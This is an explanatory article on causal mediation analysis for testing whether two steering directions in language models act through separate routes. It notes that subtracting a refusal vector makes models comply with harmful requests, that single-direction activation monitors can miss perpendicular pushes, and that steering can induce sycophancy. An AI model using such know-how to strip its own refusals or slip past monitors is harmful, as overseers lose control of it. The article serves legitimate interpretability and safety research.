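# Testing Whether Two Steering Directions Act Through Distinct Causal Pathways

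## Steering directions and the claim that they work by separate routes

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a neural network's internal activations, while the network runs, to change its behaviour. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Without retraining, one direction can make a model refuse harmless requests and another can make it flatter the user. Researchers often find several directions for related behaviours in one model, and some conclude that the directions work through separate mechanisms. This is a causal claim about the inside of the network. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed causal mediation analysis to examine claims of this kind, which concern how a treatment brings about its effect.

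### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps one long vector, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description.

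Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head reads the streams of the current token and of the tokens before it, and moves information from them into the current stream. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one token's stream at a time and transforms what is already there. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) puts it in a short account of the architecture, each component reads from the stream, computes something, and writes the result back by addition. Let a₁, a₂ and so on stand for what the attention heads of each layer add, and m₁, m₂ and so on for what the MLP blocks add. The stream after layer ℓ is then

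h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, give this sum in full. They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a steering vector added at layer 15 stays in that sum. Every head and MLP block in the later layers can respond to the vector, and part of it reaches the output step directly. This one small change can therefore affect the model's answer through a very large number of routes.

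### How researchers build and apply a steering direction

The usual recipe starts from two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h over prompts with the behaviour) − (average h over prompts without it).

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces the difference-of-means method to a simpler one, Activation Addition, which takes the difference between two prompts' activations and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition instead averages the difference over many pairs of prompts and adds it at every position as the model generates text. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call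 the difference of means the de facto standard.

To steer, the researcher replaces h at the chosen layer with h + αv and runs the rest of the network as usual. α sets the strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Refusal is the standard example. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference of means, and searched for the layer and position where the resulting vector worked best. The best layer was 15 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 20 in the larger Qwen 3 8B. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

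The same vector v can also be used to measure how far the current activation h lies along its direction. The score is the projection of h onto v, which is the dot product h·v when v has length one. Researchers use such scores to find where in a network a behaviour can be detected, and to build monitors.

Successful steering is evidence that the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour, but weak evidence about how it has that influence. Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector may affect several features at once, interact with ongoing computations, or act through a path the researcher had not considered. Finding one direction that works for refusal also does not rule out others, since the model may represent refusal in several places and forms.

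### Causes, interventions and mediators

The terms for describing how an intervention works come from outside computer science and are easiest to introduce with a medical example. Suppose a doctor prescribes a tablet that lowers blood pressure, hoping to prevent a stroke. A causal graph has a node for each variable (tablet, blood pressure, stroke, age) and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Here, arrows run from the tablet to blood pressure, from blood pressure to stroke, and from age to both blood pressure and stroke. If the tablet also makes the blood less likely to clot, the graph needs another arrow directly from the tablet to stroke.

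Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables with arrows pointing to it. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines as replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing the variable. Patients who already take the tablet may be older than those who do not, so a raw comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the tablet with the effect of age. A randomised trial avoids this problem because a coin toss, which age does not influence, decides who gets the tablet.

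A potential outcome is the result that a particular patient would have under a particular treatment. Each patient here has two, one with the tablet and one without it, and each is either a stroke or no stroke. The effect of the tablet on that patient is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because the patient either took the tablet or did not, so a trial can only compare the averages of large groups.

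Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. To measure directly how much of the tablet's benefit comes through blood pressure, a doctor would have to give a patient the tablet while keeping their blood pressure exactly where it would have been without it. Doctors can't do this. Statisticians have precise definitions for the part of the effect that comes through the mediator (the indirect effect) and the rest (the direct effect), but in medicine they have to estimate both from patients whose blood pressure was free to change.

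### A network as a causal graph

A neural network is already a causal graph. Its components are the nodes, the connections between them are the arrows, and its program supplies all the equations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that recasts interpretability research in terms of mediation analysis, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat a network's computation graph as the complete causal graph from input to output, so every component in between is a mediator. They credit Vig and others (2020), who scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effect, with popularizing the approach. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) goes further by describing activation patching, mediation analysis and steering in one formal language, as interventions on a causal model.

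The graphs are large. Counting only the connections at or after the steering layer, Cheng and colleagues found 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. But a researcher who has the model's weights has two advantages over the doctor. Software can record the value of any node during a run and overwrite it with any other value. The researcher can also see both potential outcomes for the same case, whereas a doctor cannot see how a patient who took the tablet would have done without it. The same input passed through the same weights gives the same scores for the next token, so the researcher can run one prompt with the steering direction and again without it.

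Even with access to a network's internals, researchers must choose which variables to examine. A node can be a single neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction that cuts across many neurons. Mueller and colleagues show that each choice has drawbacks. For example, neurons are easy to list, but meaningful features often do not line up with them, and finding meaningful directions requires extra tools such as classifiers or autoencoders. Two researchers who choose different nodes can describe the same network differently and both be correct.

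### Activation patching

The simplest experiment on such a graph is activation patching, which means overwriting a component's activation in one run with its value from another run. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model once and save the activations of the component.
2. Run it again under the other condition, put the saved value in place of the component's own, and let everything downstream recompute.
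3. Compare the output with that of the same run without the overwriting.

Barez and colleagues write the result as M(ordinary run) − M(patched run), where M is a single number taken from the output, commonly the difference between the scores (logits) of two possible next tokens. In most papers, the saved values come from a run on a slightly altered prompt, but researchers sometimes use zero or an average instead.

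For steering, the natural pair is a steered run and an unsteered run on the same input, which is what Cheng and colleagues use. Because the prompt is identical, any difference between the runs comes from the added vector.

Suppose M is the score of "I" (as in "I cannot help") minus the score of "Sure". On a harmless prompt, M is −2 without steering, and the model complies. Steering with the refusal direction raises M by 5, to +3, and the model refuses. The researcher then steers again but returns one attention head to its unsteered value, and M is +1. Two of the five points therefore depended on that head. If M had stayed at +3, the full steering effect would have occurred without the head's response to steering.

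The number includes effects through everything that the head's output feeds, so it does not show which later components used that output. It can also miss a head whose work another head takes over. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind a causal reading of patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the overwriting does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they picked by hand had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. The sample is too small to give a rate for the field, but it includes some of the field's best-known papers and is a reason to ask for the assumptions whenever someone reports a mechanism.

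### Why it matters whether two directions share a route

The most practical reason is monitoring. Developers increasingly monitor a model's activations as well as its text. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described systems in which small classifiers on internal activations screen for misuse and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Some monitors depend on a single direction. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, takes the difference between mean activations in successful and failed episodes, scales it to length one, and scores each new activation by its projection onto that vector.

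Such a monitor can miss changes along other directions. Suppose it tracks direction v, and something in the model pushes the stream along another direction w with strength α. The score changes from h·v to h·v + α(w·v). If v and w are perpendicular, w·v is zero and the score at that layer doesn't change, however strongly w drives the behaviour. The score at a later layer depends on how the network processes the push, which can't be determined from the geometry at the point of injection. A monitor at that later layer will register the push if the components that respond to w write something along v on the way to the output, but not if w reaches the output by another route.

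Self-reports raise a similar problem. Asking a model how it would behave is easy, but its answer may not match its behaviour, as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking. A steering direction could therefore change the answer without changing the behaviour.

Separate routes also matter when developers try to remove an unwanted behaviour. They may find a direction for it and delete that direction from the stream, or train the model until the direction fades. If a second direction produces the same behaviour through other components, that second direction will still work after the deletion. Separate routes help, however, when a developer wants to change one behaviour and keep a related one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. A developer wants to suppress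 false agreement without making the model contradict people who are right. The drawback, which the paper also notes, is that reducing a model's agreement with false claims may not reduce its flattery.

### The claim in plain form

Vennemeyer and colleagues also clearly state the reasoning behind many claims of separateness. If one internal mechanism produced several behaviours, disturbing it along one direction should affect them all, whereas if each behaviour had its own mechanism, steering should change only the targeted one. They observe selective changes and infer that the behaviours are causally separable.

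Part of the trouble is that "mechanism" is used in different senses. Mueller and colleagues note that in the causality literature it means a causal chain from a cause to an effect, whereas researchers who study the internals of networks often use it more loosely. Selective steering does not reveal a mechanism in the stricter sense, because the chain remains unobserved. Two vectors can also be quite different and still act through much the same machinery, as Cheng and colleagues report for refusal vectors with only modest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones).

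Two steering directions v and w act through separate routes when the components that carry v's effect to the output differ from those that carry w's. Here, a route is a set of connections from the injected direction to the output, defined relative to a declared list of mediators. The list is necessary because some overlap is certain, since both vectors enter the same residual stream and affect the same next-token scores. The routes can be separate only between those two points.

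Stated this way, the claim can be tested and proved wrong. If we add w to the stream while fixing the mediators on v's route at their unsteered values, the effect of w should remain, and the same should be true with v and w swapped. Fixing the mediators on a direction's own route must also weaken that direction's effect, because both effects would remain anyway if the fixed components carried neither of them.

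## Different directions, different effects and different routes

Two steering directions can be separate in three ways. They can differ in geometry, meaning that the vectors point in different directions, as measured by the cosine between them. They can differ in effect, meaning that steering with each vector changes the model's behaviour in a different way. They can differ in route, meaning that different components carry their effects to the output. Researchers often infer separate routes from a difference in geometry or effect alone, but neither difference shows that the routes are separate.

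### Perpendicular vectors that still affect each other

The case for reading independence off geometry rests on a short piece of algebra. Take two perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors r and v, with v of length one, and delete v from the stream x by subtracting the part of x that lies along v. The projection of the remainder onto r is

r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x − (x·v)(r·v) = r·x,

because r·v = 0. Deleting v therefore doesn't change the reading along r at that point in the network. Readings at later layers can still change, as with a monitor that tracks a single direction, because later components may respond to v by writing something along r.

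Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this happens in practice. They started from the usual difference-of-means refusal direction and used gradient descent to find a second, perpendicular vector that also controls refusal. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions while deleting one direction throughout the network, and at every layer they recorded the cosine between the residual stream at the last token and the other direction. Deleting either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

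They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, for every layer ℓ in a declared set of layers,

cos(x_ℓ, λ) = cos(x_ℓ without μ, λ) and cos(x_ℓ, μ) = cos(x_ℓ without λ, μ).

Here "x_ℓ without μ" is the stream at layer ℓ in a run that deletes μ after every layer up to that point. The equations require that deleting one direction does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations. To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues penalized any difference between the two sides of each equation during their search. They found several refusal directions that barely affect one another, and concluded that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

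Representational independence captures nonlinear effects that a cosine at a single layer misses, but it concerns only the two directions, not the processing downstream of them. Suppose an attention head reads both λ and μ and writes to a third direction that leads to refusal. Deleting μ changes what the head writes but not the amount of λ in the residual stream. The pair therefore counts as representationally independent, even though both directions affect refusal through the same head. Kocielnik and colleagues also distinguish overlap between vectors from dependence on shared downstream processing, and the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied have low cosines but heavily shared circuits.

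The cosine between two steering directions is also a poor predictor of their effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models along directions for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, and measured how each direction changed the other six behaviours. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a rank correlation of 0.290 with the signed change in the other behaviour. Directions that point the same way therefore tend to change behaviour the same way, but with many exceptions. The cosine's absolute value was almost unrelated to the size of the change (a correlation of 0.042).

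Nearly perpendicular vectors can also have much the same effect. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools, and deference. Over 1,800 runs, all five mainly shifted whether the agent tended to act alone or ask the user. The vectors for tool use and for risk calibration came from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.017. But the scoring partly explains the result. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at all, so those two scores could only move in opposite directions.

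### Selective effects through shared components

In a study of sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues built directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims, and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts on which the model had shown it could answer correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They then diverge, reaching about 0.07 by layer 25, and move somewhat closer again from layer 30. The praise direction has a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

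Steering mainly changed the behaviour it targeted. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, while the most affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. Selectivity was weaker for praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where the figures were 38.8 and 7.9. It also depended on the layer where the researchers added the vector. They counted a layer as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other. Between 11% and 63% of layers met this criterion, depending on the model and the behaviour.

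The starting rates may account for part of this pattern. Before steering, the model agreed with the true claims and with almost none of the false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered it to agree with more false claims and fewer true ones. Even if a single mechanism controlled both kinds of agreement, it would look like two. Strengthening it would raise only agreement with false claims, because agreement with true claims was already at its maximum, and weakening it would lower only agreement with true claims, because agreement with false claims was already near zero.

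A harder benchmark, built on popular misconceptions, avoids much of this problem because the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. On this benchmark, the selectivity ratio was 4.5 for steering false agreement and 2.9 for steering true agreement. The effects seem to differ, though less cleanly than in the controlled test.

Even perfectly selective steering would not show whether the two directions act through different routes. A single attention head could read both agreement directions and write a different output for each, so steering would be selective even though the same head carried both effects. Vennemeyer and colleagues intervened only on the residual stream, and they list the lack of tests on attention heads and MLP blocks as a limitation.

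Neuropsychologists have long debated the same inference, asking whether the brain must have separate modules for abilities A and B if one patient loses A but keeps B and another loses B but keeps A. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) recounts how Plaut and Shallice (1993) showed with small artificial networks that graded damage can produce such crossed deficits without separate modules.

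*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in current language models. Its experiments disable attention heads until a model's answers resemble one of two human language disorders, Broca's aphasia (halting and ungrammatical) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but confused). The symptoms are very different, but the two sets of heads overlap heavily. Even with heads that tied in both rankings excluded, the two kinds of lesion shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance, and the overlap was statistically significant in 9 of 13 pairs. Because these experiments disable heads rather than steer the model, they bear on whether different effects imply different components, but not on any particular steering vector.

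Two rival accounts of the causal routes behind refusal predict much the same behaviour. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The directions for the two kinds of refusal are about 75 degrees apart. They intervened with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a small number of features from a large dictionary. Switching off the 250 features most closely tied to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off the features for questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

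Khindkar and Povarova point out that this pattern fits two accounts. The model may have two distinct refusal circuits, or it may have two early classifiers that feed one shared refusal mechanism. They repeated the experiment at layers 9, 20 and 31 and favour distinct circuits, because the two sets of features matter at different depths. But two classifiers could also feed the same mechanism from different depths. At layer 31, switching off the harmful-request features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 on a five-point scale and compliance with questions about the model by 0.65. A shared late mechanism would produce this kind of spillover. The samples were small, with 10 to 20 prompts per category, and the experiment doesn't establish which account is right.

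### Similar effects and what they hide

Similar effects are not good evidence of a shared route either. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompts, including requests for help with crime, requests with missing information, and requests that treat the model as human. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They then steered three models along each direction and scored the answers to 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer.

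At high strength, the directions were almost interchangeable. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction produced refusals on at least 92% of the prompts in the first group and at least 93% in the second. These rates are close to the ceiling, where all vectors that push hard enough towards refusal will look alike. A few directions still stood out in other models. For example, the direction for requests with missing information produced refusal rates of only about 50% in Qwen 7B and 65% to 70% in Llama 3 8B.

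Two further results show differences between the directions that the refusal rate does not show. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction, from moral judgement to terse confusion. In Qwen 7B, deleting a single direction also turned between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals into non-refusals, depending on the direction. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt turned 87.1% of refusals into non-refusals.

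Joad and colleagues attribute the similar refusal rates to a core of sparse-autoencoder features that all 11 kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features that affect style. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly that features are active together at one token position. They acknowledge that their interventions do not establish causal mediation.

Research on mathematical reasoning provides clearer evidence about routes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors one at a time, each at a different layer, to improve a model's answers to maths problems. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% across six benchmarks. A vector at almost any layer raised this to between 35% and 40%, while the last-layer vector raised it to 29.4%.

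The last-layer vector has no later components to pass through, so it acts directly on the next-token scores, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without steering, reproduced about three quarters of the accuracy gain. The vector one layer earlier still has one block to pass through. Sinii and colleagues added it at different points inside that block and found that it acts partly through the MLP and partly straight on the output, and that attention patterns play little role. Both vectors improve accuracy, but their routes only partly overlap, since both act directly on the output and only the earlier one also works through the MLP.

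The evidence for vectors at earlier layers is less direct. The changes they cause become nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, which Sinii and colleagues take as a sign that different layers use different mechanisms. By the final layer, however, the average changes from all the vectors except the last one point in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. The vectors may produce these similar changes through different components or through many of the same ones, and we cannot tell which from cosines between activations.

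### A definition of separate routes

To compare routes, a researcher has to block components and see what happens to each effect. Let Y be the outcome, such as the difference between two token scores. Y(0) is its value in the unsteered run and Y(u) its value in a run steered with direction u. For a set S of mediators, Y(u; S blocked) is the outcome of a steered run that holds every mediator in S at its unsteered value. The retention of u's effect is then

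R(u, S) = [Y(u; S blocked) − Y(0)] / [Y(u) − Y(0)].

Retention is 1 if blocking S makes no difference and 0 if blocking S removes the whole effect. It can exceed 1 if S was reducing the effect, and it is undefined if u has no effect before S is blocked.

A mediator carries part of u's effect if blocking it changes the outcome of the run steered with u, either on its own or when the researcher has already blocked others. Let S_u be the set of all mediators on the declared list that carry part of u's effect, and let S_v be the same for v. The two directions have separate routes if S_u and S_v have no member in common and:

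- blocking S_u removes u's effect and spares v's: R(u, S_u) = 0 and R(v, S_u) = 1;
- blocking S_v removes v's effect and spares u's: R(v, S_v) = 0 and R(u, S_v) = 1.

Real measurements will not be exactly zero or one, so a researcher has to choose tolerances before the experiment, such as treating values below 0.1 as zero and values above 0.9 as one.

A toy network with two mediators shows what the definition demands. Let u and v stand for the amounts of two perpendicular directions in the stream, both zero without steering, and let

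M1 = 2u + v,
M2 = 2v,
Y = M1 + M2.

Adding one unit of u gives M1 = 2 and M2 = 0, so Y = 2. Adding one unit of v gives M1 = 1 and M2 = 2, so Y = 3. We block a mediator by holding it at zero.

| | Y with one unit of u | Retention of u's effect | Y with one unit of v | Retention of v's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| M1 blocked | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| M2 blocked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

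Blocking M1 removes all of u's effect and one third of v's. Blocking M2 removes none of u's effect and two thirds of v's. S_u therefore contains only M1, while S_v contains both mediators because each carries part of v's effect. The routes overlap because both sets contain M1.

Several weaker tests would miss this overlap. The vectors are perpendicular, and they are also representationally independent because M1 and M2 write only to Y, so deleting either vector never changes the amount of the other. Adding both vectors gives Y = 5, the sum of their separate effects, so additive joint steering doesn't rule out a shared component. A one-way blocking experiment can also mislead. Blocking only M2 would greatly reduce v's effect and leave u's unchanged, which might lead someone to conclude that the routes were separate.

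If M1 were 2u instead of 2u + v, the routes would be separate, with S_u = {M1} and S_v = {M2}. The two vectors are perpendicular in both networks, so we could not tell from their geometry which network we had.

### Why every route meets again at the output

Every steering effect reaches the next-token scores through the residual stream after the last layer. If a researcher's list of mediators includes that whole stream, the stream belongs to both S_u and S_v for any pair of directions, so no two directions can have separate routes. The list therefore has to end before the point where all routes merge.

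Whether two routes count as separate can depend on which layers are on the list. Suppose Gemma has two early classifiers and one shared refusal mechanism, as in the second account that Khindkar and Povarova consider. The two routes are separate if the list contains only the classifiers, but not if it also includes the shared mechanism, which carries both effects and so belongs to both S_u and S_v. Both results would be correct, but only the first would encourage someone to say that the model has two ways of refusing.

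Whether two routes look separate also depends on the size of the mediators. In the toy network with M1 = 2u and M2 = 2v, suppose that M1 and M2 are two heads in the same layer. Blocking the heads individually reveals separate routes, but blocking the whole layer removes both effects together. The list of mediators can also be too short. Sinii and colleagues found that part of an added vector travels straight along the residual stream to the output. Blocking heads and MLP blocks can't remove that part, so the list has to include the direct connection too.

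Whether two directions act through separate routes also depends on the outcome measured. If we measure M1 instead of M1 + M2 in the original toy network, both directions act entirely through M1, so their routes overlap completely. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that two refusal directions in a real model might share a route to the decision to refuse but have different routes to the wording of the refusal. Anyone claiming separate routes therefore needs to state the outcome, the mediators, the layer and strength of each steering vector, and the prompts.

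### The argument for a separate-route claim

Blocking experiments give retention figures, and it takes further assumptions to get from those figures to a conclusion about the model. The conclusion that two directions act through distinct causal pathways in the model depends on five premises:

1. **The researcher has chosen the right mediators.** The list includes everything that carries a substantial part of either effect, including the direct connection to the output, and it extends far enough through the network to include shared late components. The mediators are also small enough that two distinct processes do not count as one.

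2. **The researcher has attributed the effects to the right mediators.** The change in the outcome after blocking S_u reflects what S_u was carrying. This premise can fail if two mediators have an effect only in combination, or if a component outside the list influences both the mediator and the outcome.

3. **The blocking is valid.** Holding a component at its unsteered value while the rest of the network responds to steering creates a combination of activations that may never occur in ordinary use. The premise is that the network still works in its usual way under these conditions. It fails if, for example, another component takes over the work of the blocked one.

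4. **The model's own computation uses the route.** A large enough vector can force an effect through components that play no part in the behaviour when nobody is steering. Yap's tool-use vector, for instance, produced its new pattern of behaviour only at a strength 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream. A claim that concerns only the two vectors can do without this premise, but a claim about how the model normally refuses or flatters cannot.

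5. **The researcher has shown that the overlap is small.** Failing to detect an overlap is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large one. At layer 20, Khindkar and Povarova found that switching off the harmful-request features changed compliance with questions about the model by only 0.05 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.35. Switching off the features that belong to those questions changed compliance by 0.20, which is well inside that interval. On this measure, the data cannot exclude a cross-effect as large as the effect of the direction's own features.

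## Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Holding a component at its unsteered value during a steered run shows how much of the steering effect depends on that component's response. A researcher can also do the reverse, leaving the model unsteered and giving the component the value it would take under steering. The two experiments often give different figures for how much of the effect passes through the component. For one attention head in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, two such experiments gave 0.3 and 2.6. The difference is due to an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through a mediator (here, the component), the effect that bypasses it, and the effect that appears only when the mediator and the rest of the network change together.

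### The six quantities

Let a be the dose of steering, with a = 1 for the steered run and a = 0 for the unsteered run. Let M(a) be the mediator's value at dose a, and let Y(a, m) be the output when the dose is a and the researcher sets the mediator to m. The ordinary steered run gives Y(1, M(1)) and the ordinary unsteered run gives Y(0, M(0)). The two mixed runs are a steered run with the mediator set to its unsteered value, which gives Y(1, M(0)), and an unsteered run with the mediator set to its steered value, which gives Y(0, M(1)).

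| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The whole change that steering produces |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | The effect of steering while the mediator stays at a chosen value m |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The effect of steering while the mediator stays at its unsteered value |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The effect of moving only the mediator to its steered value |
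| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | The output lost when the mediator alone returns to its unsteered value in a steered run |
| Interaction term | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) | The change that appears only when the mediator and whatever bypasses it change together |

Adding up the formulas gives two identities:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction term,

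total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction term.

The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland introduced the pure and total effects in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates the pure direct effect with people who stop smoking and so lower their risk of a heart attack. The pure direct effect is the part of that benefit that would remain if each person's blood pressure had stayed at the value it would have had without quitting. The computer scientist Judea Pearl kept this definition but replaced "pure" with "natural".

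*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives an example in which the controlled and pure direct effects differ. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The pure direct effect of the treatment is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. The controlled direct effect is positive if the doctor fixes the aspirin at a high enough dose. There is one controlled direct effect for every value of the mediator, as Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, but there are no controlled indirect effects. This is because fixing the mediator blocks the path through it and leaves the direct path open.

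The distinction between controlled and pure direct effects matters for networks because researchers often freeze a component at zero or at its average over many prompts. If they use the same frozen value in both the steered and unsteered runs, the difference between the runs is a controlled direct effect. It equals the pure direct effect only if the frozen value has the same consequences as the component's own unsteered value on that prompt.

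### A worked example

Suppose that steering reaches the output through a mediator M and through a bypass B, which stands for everything that goes around M. Let

M = 2a,
B = a,
Y = M + B + MB.

The four runs are then:

| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsteered, with M at its steered value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Steered, with M at its unsteered value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 1 | 5 |

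The total effect is 5. Moving only the mediator raises Y from 0 to 2, so the pure indirect effect is 2. Moving only the bypass raises Y from 0 to 1, so the pure direct effect is 1. These add up to 3, and the remaining 2 of the total effect is the interaction term, 5 − 1 − 2 + 0. The total indirect effect is 5 − 1 = 4, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

The interaction comes from the product MB, which is zero unless both M and B have moved, so no fact determines which of them it belongs to. The total indirect effect includes the interaction in the mediator's share. If researchers instead report the pure indirect effect and treat the remaining 3 as direct, they assign the interaction to the bypass.

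M therefore mediates 40% of the effect (2 of 5 points) on the pure measure and 80% (4 of 5 points) on the total measure. Blocking M leaves 1 of the 5 points, a retention of 0.2, and the share on the total measure is one minus this retention. The share on the pure measure is the retention when the researcher blocks the bypass and leaves M free.

In this example, the controlled direct effect with M frozen at m is 1 + m. If M is frozen at 0, the effect is 1, which equals the pure direct effect because 0 is M's unsteered value. If M is frozen at 5, perhaps its average over some other set of prompts, the effect is 6, which is more than the total effect of steering.

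The shares also depend on the steering strength. At strength a, the output is 3a + 2a², of which 2a² is interaction. The two measures nearly agree at a = 0.1, where they are 63% and 69%, but at a = 3 they are 22% and 89%. The network's equations are the same in both cases, so a mediated share describes a direction only at a particular strength.

Tyler VanderWeele's three-way decomposition (2013), used here, splits the total effect into a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and an interaction, instead of including the interaction in the direct or the indirect effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) describes his later four-way version, which splits the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect at some reference value of the mediator and a "reference interaction". If the reference value in the example is 2, the four parts are a controlled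 direct effect of 3, a reference interaction of −2, a mediated interaction of 2 and a pure indirect effect of 2, which again add up to 5. If the reference is the mediator's own unsteered value, the reference interaction is zero and three parts are enough.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two definitions in the literature. Pearl defines it with the treatment switched off, which makes it the pure indirect effect. VanderWeele and Gao et al. define it with the treatment switched on, which makes it the total indirect effect. In the example above, the natural indirect effect would be 2 under one definition and 4 under the other.

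### When the two measures disagree completely

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then works with it to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from the interaction between drug and protein. The protein therefore mediates 0% of the benefit as measured by the pure indirect effect and 100% as measured by the total indirect effect.

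Redundancy gives the opposite result. Suppose either a head or its bypass is enough to make a model refuse, and let Y be 1 for refusal and 0 for compliance. Y is then 1 if the head, the bypass or both take their steered values, and 0 if neither does. The interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The head mediates 100% of the effect by the pure measure, but 0% by the total measure because blocking it in a steered run leaves the refusal in place.

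The pure indirect effect measures how much the output changes when the mediator alone responds as it would under steering. The total indirect effect measures how much of the steering effect disappears when the mediator is held at its unsteered value. A mediator can be sufficient for the effect but not necessary, or the reverse.

Some interaction comes only from the scale used to measure the output. Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusing are −4 without steering, and that the mediator and the bypass each add 2. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, and the mediator's share is 50% on both the pure and total measures. On the probability scale, the model refuses with probability of about 0.02 without steering, 0.12 with either effect alone and 0.50 with both. The interaction is now 0.28, and the mediator's share is 21% on the pure measure and 79% on the total measure. Two correct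 studies of the same model can therefore give different results for interaction if one uses refusal rates and the other uses differences between token scores.

### The two ways of patching

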